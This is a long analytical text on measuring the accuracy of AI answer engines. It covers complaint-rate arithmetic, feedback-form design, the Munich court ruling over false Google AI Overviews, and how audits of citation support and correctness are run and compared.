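| Errors that users report | 20 | 5 |
| Mistaken complaints | 9.5 | 9 |
| Total complaints | 29.5 | 14 |

Answers about drug interactions have twice as many errors as answers about football scores but draw less than half as many complaints. An operator that ranked topics by complaints would fix the football answers first, although a wrong answer about drugs can put someone in hospital.

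The operator also cannot calculate the error rate from the complaint rate, because that gives one equation with four unknowns. Even if it knew *r* and *f*, 14 complaints per 10,000 answers could mean an error rate of 10% if users notice 5% of errors, or about 1% if they notice 40%.

If users noticed only 1% of errors, *n·r* would equal *f*, and wrong and correct answers would be equally likely to draw a complaint. The operator would receive 10 complaints per 10,000 answers no matter how many were wrong. If users noticed even fewer errors, complaints would fall as the answers got worse.

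### How much the notice and report rates can vary

The example depends on users noticing far more errors in football scores than in drug interactions. Interviews in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) give some support for such a gap. Most participants thought they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew, but people often ask about drug interactions because they don't know the answer. One participant judged by whether the wording seemed weird, which would not help with a fluent falsehood.

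In an experiment reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants had to decide whether an AI's answers were correct. They accepted 58% of the wrong answers with one kind of explanation attached and 54% with another, so they rejected 42% and 46%, close to the 40% assumed for football. Some of those rejections were probably guesses, and people who have not been told to look for mistakes are likely to notice fewer.

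Evidence on the report rate is more indirect. Jin and colleagues paid 1,058 people to chat with AI models and write private notes about each reply. The notes contained 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, while the messages the same people sent to the models contained only 450. These counts cover style and relevance as well as errors, so they do not give a value for *r*, but they suggest that users often don't tell the model about a problem, even in a conversation, where doing so takes just a few words.

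The rate of mistaken complaints, *f*, depends partly on what the operator counts. If it treats every thumbs-down as a report of an error, *f* includes users who found a correct answer too long. Raising *f* from 0.1% to 1% in the example would produce 115 complaints per 10,000 answers about football and 95 about drugs, so the two topics would look almost equally bad. Only 20 of the football complaints and 5 of the drug complaints would come from users who had noticed an error, and the rest would concern correct answers.

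### What complaints are good for

Complaints are more useful for comparing a topic with its own past. If complaints about football jump overnight while *n*, *r* and *f* stay the same, the error rate has probably risen, perhaps because the engine has started to retrieve last season's results. The operator can infer this without knowing the values of the three rates.

How quickly the operator notices a jump in errors depends on the topic. If the error rate doubled for both topics, complaints per 10,000 answers would rise from 29.5 to 49 for football, but only from 14 to 18 for drugs. A count of 14 typically varies by about 4 by chance, so the operator could easily miss the change for drugs. With a million answers, drug complaints would rise from 1,400 to 1,800, while chance variation would typically be about 40. For topics where users notice few errors, complaints can reveal a rise in errors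 only if there is a lot of traffic.

A sudden change can also have causes other than errors. Moving the thumbs-down button changes *r*, and a news story about a famous mistake may make users more alert and raise *n*. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that the share of thumbs-up among Claude users' ratings fell from 75.7% in October 2024 to 73.4% in November, in samples of 42,857 each. With samples that large, the fall is too big to be chance, but it could come from different users, different questions or worse replies. The paper considers trends over time informative but warns against comparing such rates with general traffic, because people who click a thumb are a self-selected group.

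Complaints also help reviewers find examples of errors faster. In the football case, about 68% of complaints concern a real error, whereas only 5% of answers picked at random would contain one. For drug interactions, the figures are 36% and 10%. One confirmed error can lead to many more. If the engine took a wrong score from an outdated page, the operator can check every other answer that used the page, including those that nobody complained about.

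The text of a complaint can also help correct an error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in replies to difficult questions, for example by swapping one name for another or reversing a condition in code. They asked language models to improve the replies, with and without a simulated user's complaint. A small model fixed 43% of the errors without the complaint and 78% with it. A larger model fixed 86% without it and 96% with it. Real complaints are often vaguer than the simulated ones, and some are wrong, so someone still has to check them before changing an answer.

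The examples will mostly be errors that users can recognise. A fan complains that the engine named the wrong goalscorer, but 950 of the 1,000 wrong answers about drug interactions look correct to their readers.

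## Collecting reports from users, experts and people the answers describe

If everyone who noticed an error in the drug example pressed the report button, the operator would receive 50 reports instead of 5, and improving the button takes little work. But to learn about the 950 errors that nobody noticed, the operator needs people who examine the answers more closely than their readers did, or a way to contact readers after events have shown that an answer was wrong.

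### Where the button goes and what it asks

For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with the shopping site eBay to study feedback forms. Of the 40 AI products they looked at, 8 had no way to comment on the output. They catalogued the forms in the other 32, which included ChatGPT and Google Search, and had 24 eBay employees assess a selection of them. Then 13 eBay buyers and sellers tried a prototype form in one-hour video interviews.

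All the participants noticed thumbs icons directly below the AI's output. Buttons are harder to find when they are in a menu or appear only after the user hovers over or long-presses the text. Some products accepted feedback on a computer but not on a phone.

The thumbs buttons worked well for unhelpful or irrelevant replies. But when a problem seemed serious or technical, some participants saw the thumbs as just a vote and searched the menus for a way to report it. Others wanted to tell the chatbot directly. A user who finds a dangerous mistake may therefore ignore the button that collects complaints about length and tone. Frik and colleagues recommend a separate "Report a problem" option in a menu, even though menus are harder to find. When they put a flag beside the thumbs instead, some participants couldn't tell how it differed from a thumbs-down.

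The researchers suggest that, after a user clicks thumbs-down, the form should offer six to eight ready-made reasons, let the user choose several, and include an "Other" option and a comment box. All of these should be optional, because someone who thinks the details are compulsory may leave without sending even the thumbs-down. The eBay employees found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate" on existing forms, and the researchers warn that labels such as "Not helpful" may lead people to focus on usefulness rather than other problems. An answer engine could keep complaints about correctness, support and satisfaction apart by offering "This is false", "The linked page doesn't say this" and "This isn't what I wanted" as separate reasons.

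The form should also save the question, the answer and the links automatically. Most participants thought this context would help eBay fix the problem, and many said they probably wouldn't bother to attach a screenshot.

The interviews do not show how many more reports a better form would bring in. eBay funded the research and employs two of the four researchers, although the other two ran the user tests. More importantly, the participants didn't have to find any errors. The researchers described a problem, such as an inaccurate reply, and asked them to imagine they had run into it. The tests are therefore relevant to the report rate but not to the notice rate.

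### Marking a single claim

The conversation itself is partly what stops people from giving useful feedback. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 users of AI assistants and identified four barriers. The assistant loses track of the goal, so users give up or start again. Its statements are hard to verify. Users struggle to explain what is wrong, and they often give too little detail, such as just typing "try again".

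Some of the less experienced users had never thought of giving feedback. "I didn't know it was possible," one said. Another interviewee described checking replies as "more of a gut check" than a line-by-line reading. A better feedback form can help the first person, but the second may not notice errors to report.

To lower these barriers, Sharma and colleagues built a version of ChatGPT in which users could highlight a passage in green or red and attach a comment. The software sent each comment to the model with the highlighted passage. Twenty people wrote one text with ordinary ChatGPT and another with the new version. The share of their feedback that was specific enough to act on rose from 66% to 91%, and the average message grew from 242 to 585 characters. The share that was clearly worded rose from 78% to 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. Nine of the 20 still felt that the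 burden of giving the right feedback was on them.

The new version also had other tools, including one in which the model asked users what they meant, so the results cannot be attributed to highlighting alone. The tasks were also favourable, because participants wrote about their own experiences, such as in a fellowship application, and knew what the text should say. People who ask an answer engine about a drug usually lack that knowledge.

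When users recognise an error, letting them mark the specific claim helps the operator find it. Suppose an answer gives a library's address, Sunday closing time and parking price. A thumbs-down could refer to any of them. If the user highlights "8 pm" and picks "This is false", the operator can check the source passage for the closing time. An optional question, "How do you know?", might prompt the user to link to the library's new notice. The operator shouldn't treat the unmarked claims as confirmed, since the user may not have considered them.

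### Correcting each step, or simulating someone who would

Dai and colleagues propose a "User Debug Mode" to trace errors that arise before the answer is written. It lets willing users correct every stage of producing an answer. In their example, a user asks for help planning a trip to SIGIR 2025, a research conference. The user deletes a search for sightseeing, adds one for registration fees, and moves the search for the conference dates ahead of the one for flights. The user then removes the 2023 proceedings from the retrieved pages and ranks the official announcement above a news article. When the answer is finished, the user reports that the venue and the dates it gives, July 15–19, are wrong. After each correction, the engine reruns the later stages and keeps the edits as training material.

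This would show the operator where an answer went wrong, but users would have to do much of the work that they came to the engine to avoid. Their corrections also need checking. The corrected answer in the example gives the dates as July 13–17, but the publication details on the paper's first page give July 13–18.

For everyone else, Dai and colleagues propose a "Shadow User Mode". A language model receives a profile of the user, based on data such as past searches, and suggests corrections the user would probably make. The user confirms them at first, but as the simulation improves, it increasingly makes corrections without confirmation.

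A simulated user can learn that someone prefers cheap hotels or official websites, but it may not have the facts needed to correct an answer. The prompts that Dai and colleagues sketch contain the user's profile, the question and the engine's own work at that stage, which may not include the library's new closing time. The simulation could still help indirectly. If it rejects the old page because this user likes recent sources, the engine may search again and find the new notice on the library's website. But a general rule in favour of recent pages might have found the notice without a simulated user. If the new hours appear only on a sign on the door, a person standing outside can read them, but no simulation can work them out from a profile. Asking the real user to confirm a suggested correction doesn't solve this either, because someone who couldn't judge the original answer can rarely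 judge the replacement.

Since correcting an answer takes effort, the proposal includes a "feedback store" where users could sell their corrected searches as templates. Contributors would earn money from sales or from views, downloads and successfully resolved queries. A good template for planning conference trips might sell for years, but a corrected closing time is worth little once the hours change again. A correction to an answer about a rare drug combination would find few buyers, however important it was. Paying for views and downloads also rewards popular templates, even if they are wrong. Dai and colleagues present the proposal as a vision and did not test any part of it.

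### Asking people who would not have reported anything

All the channels so far depend on volunteers. An operator can reduce this self-selection by choosing answers at random and then asking people about them.

The cheapest way is to show a short question, such as "Did you notice anything false in this answer?", to a random sample of users. Take the invented figures for football scores and drug interactions again, and suppose that the operator asks about 10,000 answers on each topic and gets replies for 20% of them, regardless of whether the answer was right:

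| | Football scores | Drug interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Replies about wrong answers | 100 | 200 |
| Errors that these users noticed | 40 | 10 |
| Correct answers that users call false | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Error rate according to users | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| True error rate | 5% | 10% |

Asking users at random whether an answer was correct largely removes the effect of how often they report the errors they notice, because they no longer have to take the initiative. But users still notice a smaller share of the errors in drug answers than in football answers, so drug answers still look more accurate. The question also interrupts people, and some will click anything to dismiss it. Those who reply may differ from those who don't, but the operator knows whom it asked and can compare the two groups' questions.

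Asking users later can raise the share of errors they notice. If the operator writes on Monday to a random sample of users who asked about a library's hours, those who found the door locked can say so. The operator needs permission to contact them and has to store their questions until then. Some users will have forgotten the answer or never acted on it. The operator should also ask what users did, because someone who arrived at 3 pm and left at 4 would truthfully report that the library was open even if the answer gave the wrong closing time.

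Many answers have no outcome that the user can observe:

| Wrong answer | What the user may find out later |
|---|---|
| The library is open until 8 pm | The door is locked, if they come after 5 pm |
| The library is closed on Sundays | Nothing, because they stay at home |
| This change will repair your program | The program still fails, or fails in a new way months later |
| These two medicines are safe together | Often nothing, if harm is rare or slow |
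| The treaty dates from 1648 | Nothing, unless another source contradicts it |

Wrong answers about combining medicines are the most worrying case, because asking users what happened afterward can produce false reassurance. If a combination seriously harmed 1 in 50 people who took it, 49 of every 50 users who took it on the AI's advice could truthfully reply that everything went well.

For answers like these, the operator can pay a panel to check them. Each member would receive randomly chosen questions similar to ones they ask. A keen gardener, for example, would check answers about lawns and understand what the person wanted to know. Frik and colleagues paid participants $50 for an hour. At that rate, a ten-minute check costs about $8, and checking 1,000 answers costs about $8,300, or twice that if two people check each one. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* earned £12.50 an hour,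 and at that rate the same check would cost about £2.

Payment alone isn't enough, because participants in that experiment who opened more pages were no better at catching the chatbot's mistakes. Panel members could reduce the risk of confirming a wrong answer by answering the question themselves before seeing the engine's reply and by submitting the passage that settles the question, though both precautions take time. The operator must also remove anything private before showing real users' questions to strangers, which may exclude many of the medical and legal questions where errors do the most harm.

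### People who know the subject or the source

A pharmacist can recognise a dangerous answer that looks fine to a patient. Subject experts therefore raise the notice rate most for the errors that users are least likely to notice. However, they cost more than a general panel, and they see other people's answers only if the operator shows them. They also can't catch every error. A pharmacist may not know when the local library closes, and a librarian who does know may never ask an AI about it.

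Publishers know their own pages, so they can judge especially well whether those pages support an answer's claims. An operator could send them a sample of the claims it attributes to their pages and ask them to mark any they don't recognise. This would miss answers that accurately repeat a page's errors. Publishers also have a commercial dispute with answer engines over lost visitors, so the operator would have to check their objections like anyone else's.

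The people and firms that an answer describes falsely have the strongest motive to complain, and they usually know the truth. A regional court in Munich ruled on such a complaint on 28 May (LG München I, 2026).

### The false overviews about a Munich publisher

The complainants were a publishing house, which sells books and magazines through an online shop, and one of its companies. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". On 20 and 26 January 2026, that search produced AI Overviews that confirmed the suspicion. They described subscription traps and frequent name changes, linked the shop to other, dubious companies, and advised customers what to do. The first source was a law firm's warning, which didn't mention the publishers.

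The false overviews came to light because a person saved them. A Mr K. emailed copies to a Mr S., and the emails later helped convince the court that Google had shown the text. The judgment gives no further details about either man.

On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter and an email. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. According to the publishers, a very similar overview appeared on 10 February. On 24 February, more than three weeks after the complaint, Google asked for further information. The publishers struggled to get an answer even though they had lawyers, copies of the text and a strong financial interest. A private person with the same problem might well have given up when referred to the form.

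The court ruled that the overviews were Google's own statements because they had their own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The judges rejected Google's argument that it was only displaying other people's information and was liable only if someone alerted it to an obvious violation. Google could have checked whether the linked pages supported the overviews without contacting anyone or having inside knowledge of the publishing business, but it had not done so even after the complaint.

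Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that people are normally still liable for a statement even if readers could disprove it by further research. The overview was complete in itself and gave readers no reason to check it. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

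The court issued an interim injunction forbidding Google from repeating most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. By then the overviews had changed and included a warning not to confuse the shop with one of the dubious companies. The judges did not accept this as a lasting correction, because Google had made no binding promise and could not rule out that the old claims would return.

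An operator could learn from the ruling, but it shouldn't copy the result into a list of true and false claims, because the court's decisions followed rules about who must prove what. The publishers denied the link to the dubious companies in a sworn statement, and Google offered no real evidence against it. For other claims, such as that the shop failed to unlock digital content that customers had paid for, Google had the burden of proof. The court found the critical customer reviews Google produced insufficient and treated the claims as untrue. The publishers lost on a claim that they worked with a debt-collection firm, because they had to show that it was false and had not done so. A reviewer who wants to know whether each claim is correct would still have to investigate.

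Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal. In The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, the company says the case is about "specific and narrow errors". According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), it had earlier said that the "overwhelming majority" of overviews are accurate. The case can't settle whether that is true, because it establishes that Google showed false claims about two firms but not how many other firms have the same problem.

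### Errors without a complainant

The people an answer describes will mostly complain about unflattering claims. If the overview had praised the shop for a service it doesn't offer, the publishers would have had little reason to call a lawyer. Some of their complaints will be about true claims.

Many wrong answers, such as a false treaty date or a wrong tax threshold, don't describe any person or company with a reason to report the error to Google. When an answer does affect a company's interests, the company may object only to errors that harm it. A drug manufacturer is likely to object if an answer wrongly lists a dangerous interaction between its medicine and another. It has less reason to object if the answer omits a real interaction, and a patient who believes that answer doesn't know there is anything to report.

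## Auditing a sample of answers and their citations

An operator can choose a sample of answers and pay people to check them without waiting for complaints. These checks can catch errors that no reader would question, such as a wrong treaty date. Outsiders can run the same kind of audit by typing questions into the public product. Published audits of answer engines have found failure rates from 9% to more than 60%, and much of that spread comes from decisions the auditors made before judging any answers.

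An audit has seven steps:

1. Choose the population of questions.
2. Draw a sample from it.
3. Save each answer and its cited pages as the user would have seen them.
4. Split the answer into claims.
5. Judge whether the cited pages support each claim.
6. Judge whether each claim is correct, using independent evidence.
7. Record how serious each error is.

### Choosing the questions and drawing the sample

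The population is the set of questions that the error rate will describe. An operator can use every question in its log for a given month. Outsiders don't have access to the log, so they need a substitute set of questions.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used searches that Google publishes as trending. Every day for 40 days in March and April 2026, their software collected trending searches in 19 categories and entered them into Google from a server in Virginia, for a total of 55,393 searches. People had really made these searches, but their topics followed the news, so more than half concerned sport and only 0.5% concerned health. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of all the searches, which produced 7,583 overviews, only 74 of them about health.

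In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They picked communities where good answers need expert knowledge and companies have something to sell. Their results therefore apply to questions on which a bad source can do real damage, and much less to low-stakes questions such as football scores.

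If results differ a lot between topics, the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of questions. An auditor can test this by recalculating the rate with a different mix. Xu and colleagues' 55,393 searches contained only 32,608 different queries, because a story can trend for days. When they recalculated with equal weight for each query, the share of claims that the cited pages supported rose only from 89.0% to 89.1%.

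A simple random sample gives every answer in the population the same chance of selection. It works badly for rare but dangerous topics. If questions about drugs make up 1% of traffic, 1,000 random answers will include about ten of them. The operator can instead draw 500 answers about drugs and 500 about everything else, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose reviewers find 50 wrong answers about drugs (10%) and 20 wrong answers on other subjects (4%). Adding them together gives 70 out of 1,000, or 7%, which is far too high. The operator has to weight each group by its share of traffic:

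overall error rate = 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 4% = 4.06%

Seo and colleagues drew 400 questions from each community, because otherwise the programming site Stack Overflow would have dominated the sample. Equal samples suit a comparison between subjects, but the overall rates don't correspond to any real engine's traffic. An operator can check its own sample by comparing the mix of topics, languages and devices with the mix in its log. Unplanned differences mean something went wrong in the selection.

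### Saving what the user saw

Google's overviews change from day to day. When Xu and colleagues compared overviews for the same search on different days, only 0.06% of the pairs had identical text. On average, about 16% of all the links in a pair appeared in both overviews. An auditor who repeats yesterday's search will almost certainly be checking a different answer. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They looked for faults including answers that changed when the facts had stayed the same.

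The cited pages may also change before the auditor saves them. On climate searches, the software used by Xu and colleagues found support for only 48% of claims, far below any other topic. Most of these searches were about the weather. Google appears to have taken its temperatures from a live feed, and the cited weather sites showed new figures when the software visited them, often hours or days later. An unusually low score on a fast-changing topic is a typical sign that the auditor saved the pages too late.

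The same problem affects correctness, because the facts can change after an assistant answers. For EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in the European Broadcasting Union and its partner network tested four AI assistants. The organisers dated each reply and told the journalists assessing it to judge it by the facts as of that day, so that an assistant wasn't marked down because a story had since changed.

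Some pages can't be saved. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) got errors from about 15% of the addresses they tried, because of paywalls and dead links. Seo and colleagues retrieved only 58% of theirs, mainly because forums block automated visitors. Xu and colleagues didn't try to read Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which made up 14% of their links.

An auditor should record claims that rest on missing pages as unchecked, because counting them as unsupported would make the engine look worse than it is. Seo and colleagues left the missing pages out and describe their failure rates as lower bounds, since forums are often poor sources. That is plausible for source quality, but nobody knows whether engines also misquote forums more often than other sites, so the measured rate of misquotation could be too high or too low.

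*From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns that the displayed links are not a full record of what the engine retrieved. An operator should therefore also save the passages the engine gave to the model. If a claim is missing from the cited page but appears in another retrieved passage, the engine has attached the wrong link. If no passage contains the claim, the model has probably added it.

### Splitting the answer into claims

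Most answers mix statements of different quality, so auditors split them into claims. Xu and colleagues had a language model do this, instructing it to put one fact in each claim, replace pronouns with names, drop repetitions, and keep attributions. For example, the model must not shorten "John Smith said the law would take effect in July 2026" to "The law would take effect in July 2026", because the answer may be right about what Smith said even if Smith was wrong about the law.

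How an auditor splits an answer into claims affects the error rate. Suppose a sentence gives the date, the city and two television channels for an event, and one channel is wrong. An auditor who treats the sentence as one claim records an error rate of 100%, while an auditor who splits it into four records 25%. Claim-level error rates therefore can't be compared between audits that use different splitting rules.

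Software also overlooks claims. Two people checked 1,379 claims that a model had extracted from 100 overviews and found only 24 faulty, but the model had left out 273 facts. In the researchers' example, an overview listed ESPN, ABC, NFL Network and ESPN Deportes as broadcasters of the NFL draft, and the model extracted a claim for each one except ESPN. The omissions do no harm if the missing claims are as well supported as the others, but nobody checked whether they are.

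The instructions also exclude advice and recommendations, because these often can't be called true or false. In a health overview, this rule could exclude the most important sentence, such as advice to take two medicines together. An operator should rewrite such advice as a checkable claim, for example that the combination is safe for adults at the usual dose.

### One answer, two judgements

Suppose a user asks about working at the town library on Sunday and parking there. The engine replies: "The library is on Mill Street and is open until 8 pm on Sundays. It has 40 study desks, and parking is free all day." The first sentence links to the library's old page, which gives the address and the 8 pm closing time. The second links to the council's page about car parks, which lists two hours of free parking and doesn't mention desks.

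| Claim | Does the linked page support it? | Is it correct? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library is on Mill Street | Yes | Yes, the auditor found it there | None |
| It is open until 8 pm on Sundays | Yes, the old page gives this time | No, it now closes at 5 pm | Serious: a wasted trip |
| It has 40 study desks | No, the page doesn't mention desks | Yes, a librarian confirmed it | Minor: the reader can't confirm it from the link |
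| Parking is free all day | No, the page gives two hours | No, the sign in the car park also gives two hours | Serious: a fine |

Of the four claims, only the address is both correct and supported by its linked page. The engine copied the closing time accurately from a page that was wrong, and it gave the correct number of desks but cited the wrong source. The fourth claim is neither correct nor supported. A summary reading "50% supported, 50% correct" would not show that only one claim is both.

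Whether a source supports a claim and whether the claim is correct are easier to judge separately if different people make the two judgements. If an answer says the library closes at 8 pm and the cited page agrees, the reviewer checking support has to mark the claim as supported, even if they know the library closes at 5 pm. A reviewer judging correctness shouldn't give the claim credit for having a source.

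Anyone judging whether sources support a claim also needs a rule about which text counts. Oumi, the company that tested AI Overviews for The New York Times, used only the passages that Google's links pointed to. Xu and colleagues used the full text of every page the overview cited, so a claim passed if any of those pages supported it. Seo and colleagues compared each citing sentence with each page it cited separately, so a sentence with three links fails twice if only one of the pages supports it.

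Narayanan Venkit and colleagues fill in two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. They mark the sources each statement cites in one grid and the sources that support it in the other. If the library's old page had mentioned the desks, the grids would show that the engine had found good evidence but linked to the wrong page. If no source supports a statement, its row in the support grid stays empty.

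### Independent evidence and severity

To judge correctness, the auditor needs evidence that the engine didn't supply. In Oumi's test, Google's overview gave 1987 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened. It cited a Facebook post that didn't date the opening, a vague travel blog, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. A Jamaican newspaper settled the question that these pages couldn't, because it had reported the opening the day after it took place, in May 1986.

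A second website isn't independent evidence if it copied the first, or if an AI wrote it from the same material. A phone call may be the best way to check a business's opening hours. Reviewers need a "cannot determine" option, because otherwise they will guess, and their guesses will tend to agree with the answer they are checking.

Auditors who check thousands of answers usually compare them with a prepared list of correct ones. Mistakes in the list make right answers look wrong. These mistakes tend to show up where the engine and several good sources agree with each other but not with the list, so a reviewer should check a sample of the apparent errors by hand.

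Severity is the last thing to record. In the broadcasters' audit, journalists rated each reply as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, an issue was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. 81% of the replies had some kind of issue, and 45% had a significant one. Project teams then checked whether the evidence supported each significant issue. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch serious errors that the journalists missed. Reviewing some of the clean replies as well would show how often that happens.

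A page can also support a correct claim and still be a poor basis for a decision. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health information, separates whether a source exists and supports a claim from whether it is adequate for what the user intends to do. A personal blog may state the right dose of a drug, but a patient shouldn't have to rely on it.

### How well Google's overviews match their sources

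Xu and colleagues extracted an average of about 13 claims per overview and used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to judge 98,020 of them. They gave the model the claims from each overview and the text of the cited pages. For each claim, the model had to choose one of five labels, name the relevant pages and give the evidence. They also told it to check that each number was matched to the right item, since an overview can contain all the right figures but swap two of them.

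| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly states the claim | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only loosely | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 pm | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages contradict each other | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* is from 2024 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon | 2.7% |
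| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to the 11.0% of claims reported as unsupported. Most of these claims were missing from the cited pages. "Incorrect" means only that a cited page contradicts the claim. The researchers didn't check any claim against independent evidence, so the 8 pm closing time would have counted as "clear", and the 11% is not the share of claims that were false.

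The line between loose support and no support is debatable. In the Oscars example, one page gave 10:30 pm as the end of the 2025 ceremony, and another gave the usual length of the show. The claim about 2026 is a reasonable inference, but a strict reader would say neither page supports it. If all the vague claims counted as failures, the rate would be 15.4%.

Two annotators checked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. The other two verdicts were too generous. This is a strong result, but 20 verdicts per label is a small sample. The result is hardest to interpret for omitted claims, because the annotators worked from the pages the model had matched to each claim, and the model was instructed to list no pages for claims it labeled omitted.

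The social media and video pages that the software hadn't read are a bigger source of doubt. About 60% of the claims marked "incorrect" or "omitted" came from overviews that also cited such pages. If those pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. The true figure is probably in between, since those pages are unlikely to support every claim that the other sources don't.

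Excluding the faulty climate figure, support ranged from 77% for jobs and education to 95% for health. Part of the gap came from searches about school closures, where the cited pages had changed. Without those searches, support for jobs and education rose to 88%. The health figure is encouraging, but it comes from only 74 overviews and excludes advice.

The unsupported claims were also unevenly spread across overviews. If every overview had 13 claims and the unsupported ones fell at random, about 22% of overviews would contain none. The actual figure was 42%, while in 2.7% of overviews the sources supported fewer than half of the claims. Very short overviews explain some of this, but unsupported claims also seem to cluster, so the 98,020 claims carry less information than the same number from separate overviews would.

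An operator that switches to more reputable sources can't assume that its answers will follow them more closely. Xu and colleagues scored websites using existing credibility ratings and found that a source's quality was largely independent of whether it supported the answer. Seo and colleagues found much the same in 761,495 pairs of sentences and cited pages from ten AI models. They judged that 30.6% of the citations misrepresented the page and that 27.1% used an unsuitable type of source, such as a blog for a medical question. Only 8% of the citations from OpenAI's GPT-5 used unsuitable sources, but 42% misrepresented the page. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku, 30% used unsuitable sources and 12% misrepresented the page.

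### More correct answers with weaker links

Oumi judged whether the answers were correct as well as whether the cited sources supported them. The New York Times commissioned the analysis and published it in April 2026. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the article, gives the results of two rounds of 4,326 searches. The questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test in which each question has one short correct answer.

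| | October 2025, Gemini 2 | February 2026, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct overviews that their links did not fully support | 37% | 56% |

Google's new model therefore gave more correct answers, but they were harder to confirm. Multiplying the figures shows that the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Webb reports that accuracy and unsupported claims also increased among the questions Oumi could assess in both rounds, so a change in which overviews it could check probably doesn't explain the trend.

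An AI answer can be wrong even when it links to a good source. In one of the article's examples, Google was asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame. It linked to the organisation's website, which listed Ma among 165 people, but replied that there was no record of it. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a similar mistake. Asked about a river near Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found the right tourism page but named the wrong river.

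Google objected that some of the reference answers are wrong. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on Google's corrected version of SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. This suggests that the mistakes had a limited effect, although three points still matter when the error rate is nine percent.

Google's other objection, that people don't search for such things, is harder to dismiss, because the corrected version uses a subset of the same questions. The Decoder points out that OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong in an earlier trial, so the 9% may well be too high for everyday searches. Google could settle the matter by auditing a random sample from its own log and publishing the result.

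The graders can also make mistakes. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge correctness and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge support. Webb describes a hand check of 25 accurate overviews in which the support grader raised no false alarms and missed about 3% of the unsupported claims. Twenty-five overviews are too few to estimate the grader's error rate precisely, though they can show that it isn't very unreliable.

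The article's weakest figure is its estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is roughly 50 million. But this calculation assumes that every search produces an overview. Google showed one for 13.7% of the trending searches and for about 42% of the searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. Those shares would reduce the estimate to between 7 and 22 million errors an hour, and even that range assumes that ordinary questions are as hard as SimpleQA's.

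### Audits with other questions and judges

In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They tested every tool on ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

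The researchers had picked excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search, so the tools failed at something a free alternative did well. But few users paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from, and the test doesn't measure how often the tools answer normal questions wrongly. It did find broken citations, which comparing answers with a list of correct ones would miss. In response to 200 queries, Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages.

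The broadcasters started from questions their audiences had really searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" They asked 30 of them in 14 languages in May and June 2025, and 271 journalists assessed 2,709 replies. The questions weren't quite natural either, because each began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. The counts in the appendix show why sourcing and accuracy need separate scores:

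| Assistant | Significant problem with sourcing | Significant problem with factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 15% | 18% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the worst sourcing but the fewest serious factual errors. A reply without links counted as a sourcing failure, even if everything in it was true. Someone who saw only the overall rate of significant issues (76% for Gemini and 30% to 37% for the others) would probably conclude that Gemini gave the most false information.

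In SourceCheckup, a 2025 test of medical answers by Wu, Wu and colleagues, 50% to 90% of responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported by their sources. Xu and colleagues cite this as a share of statements, but SourceCheckup counted whole responses, which fail if a single statement lacks support. The gap between this range and the 11% for Google's claims is therefore much less alarming than it first appears.

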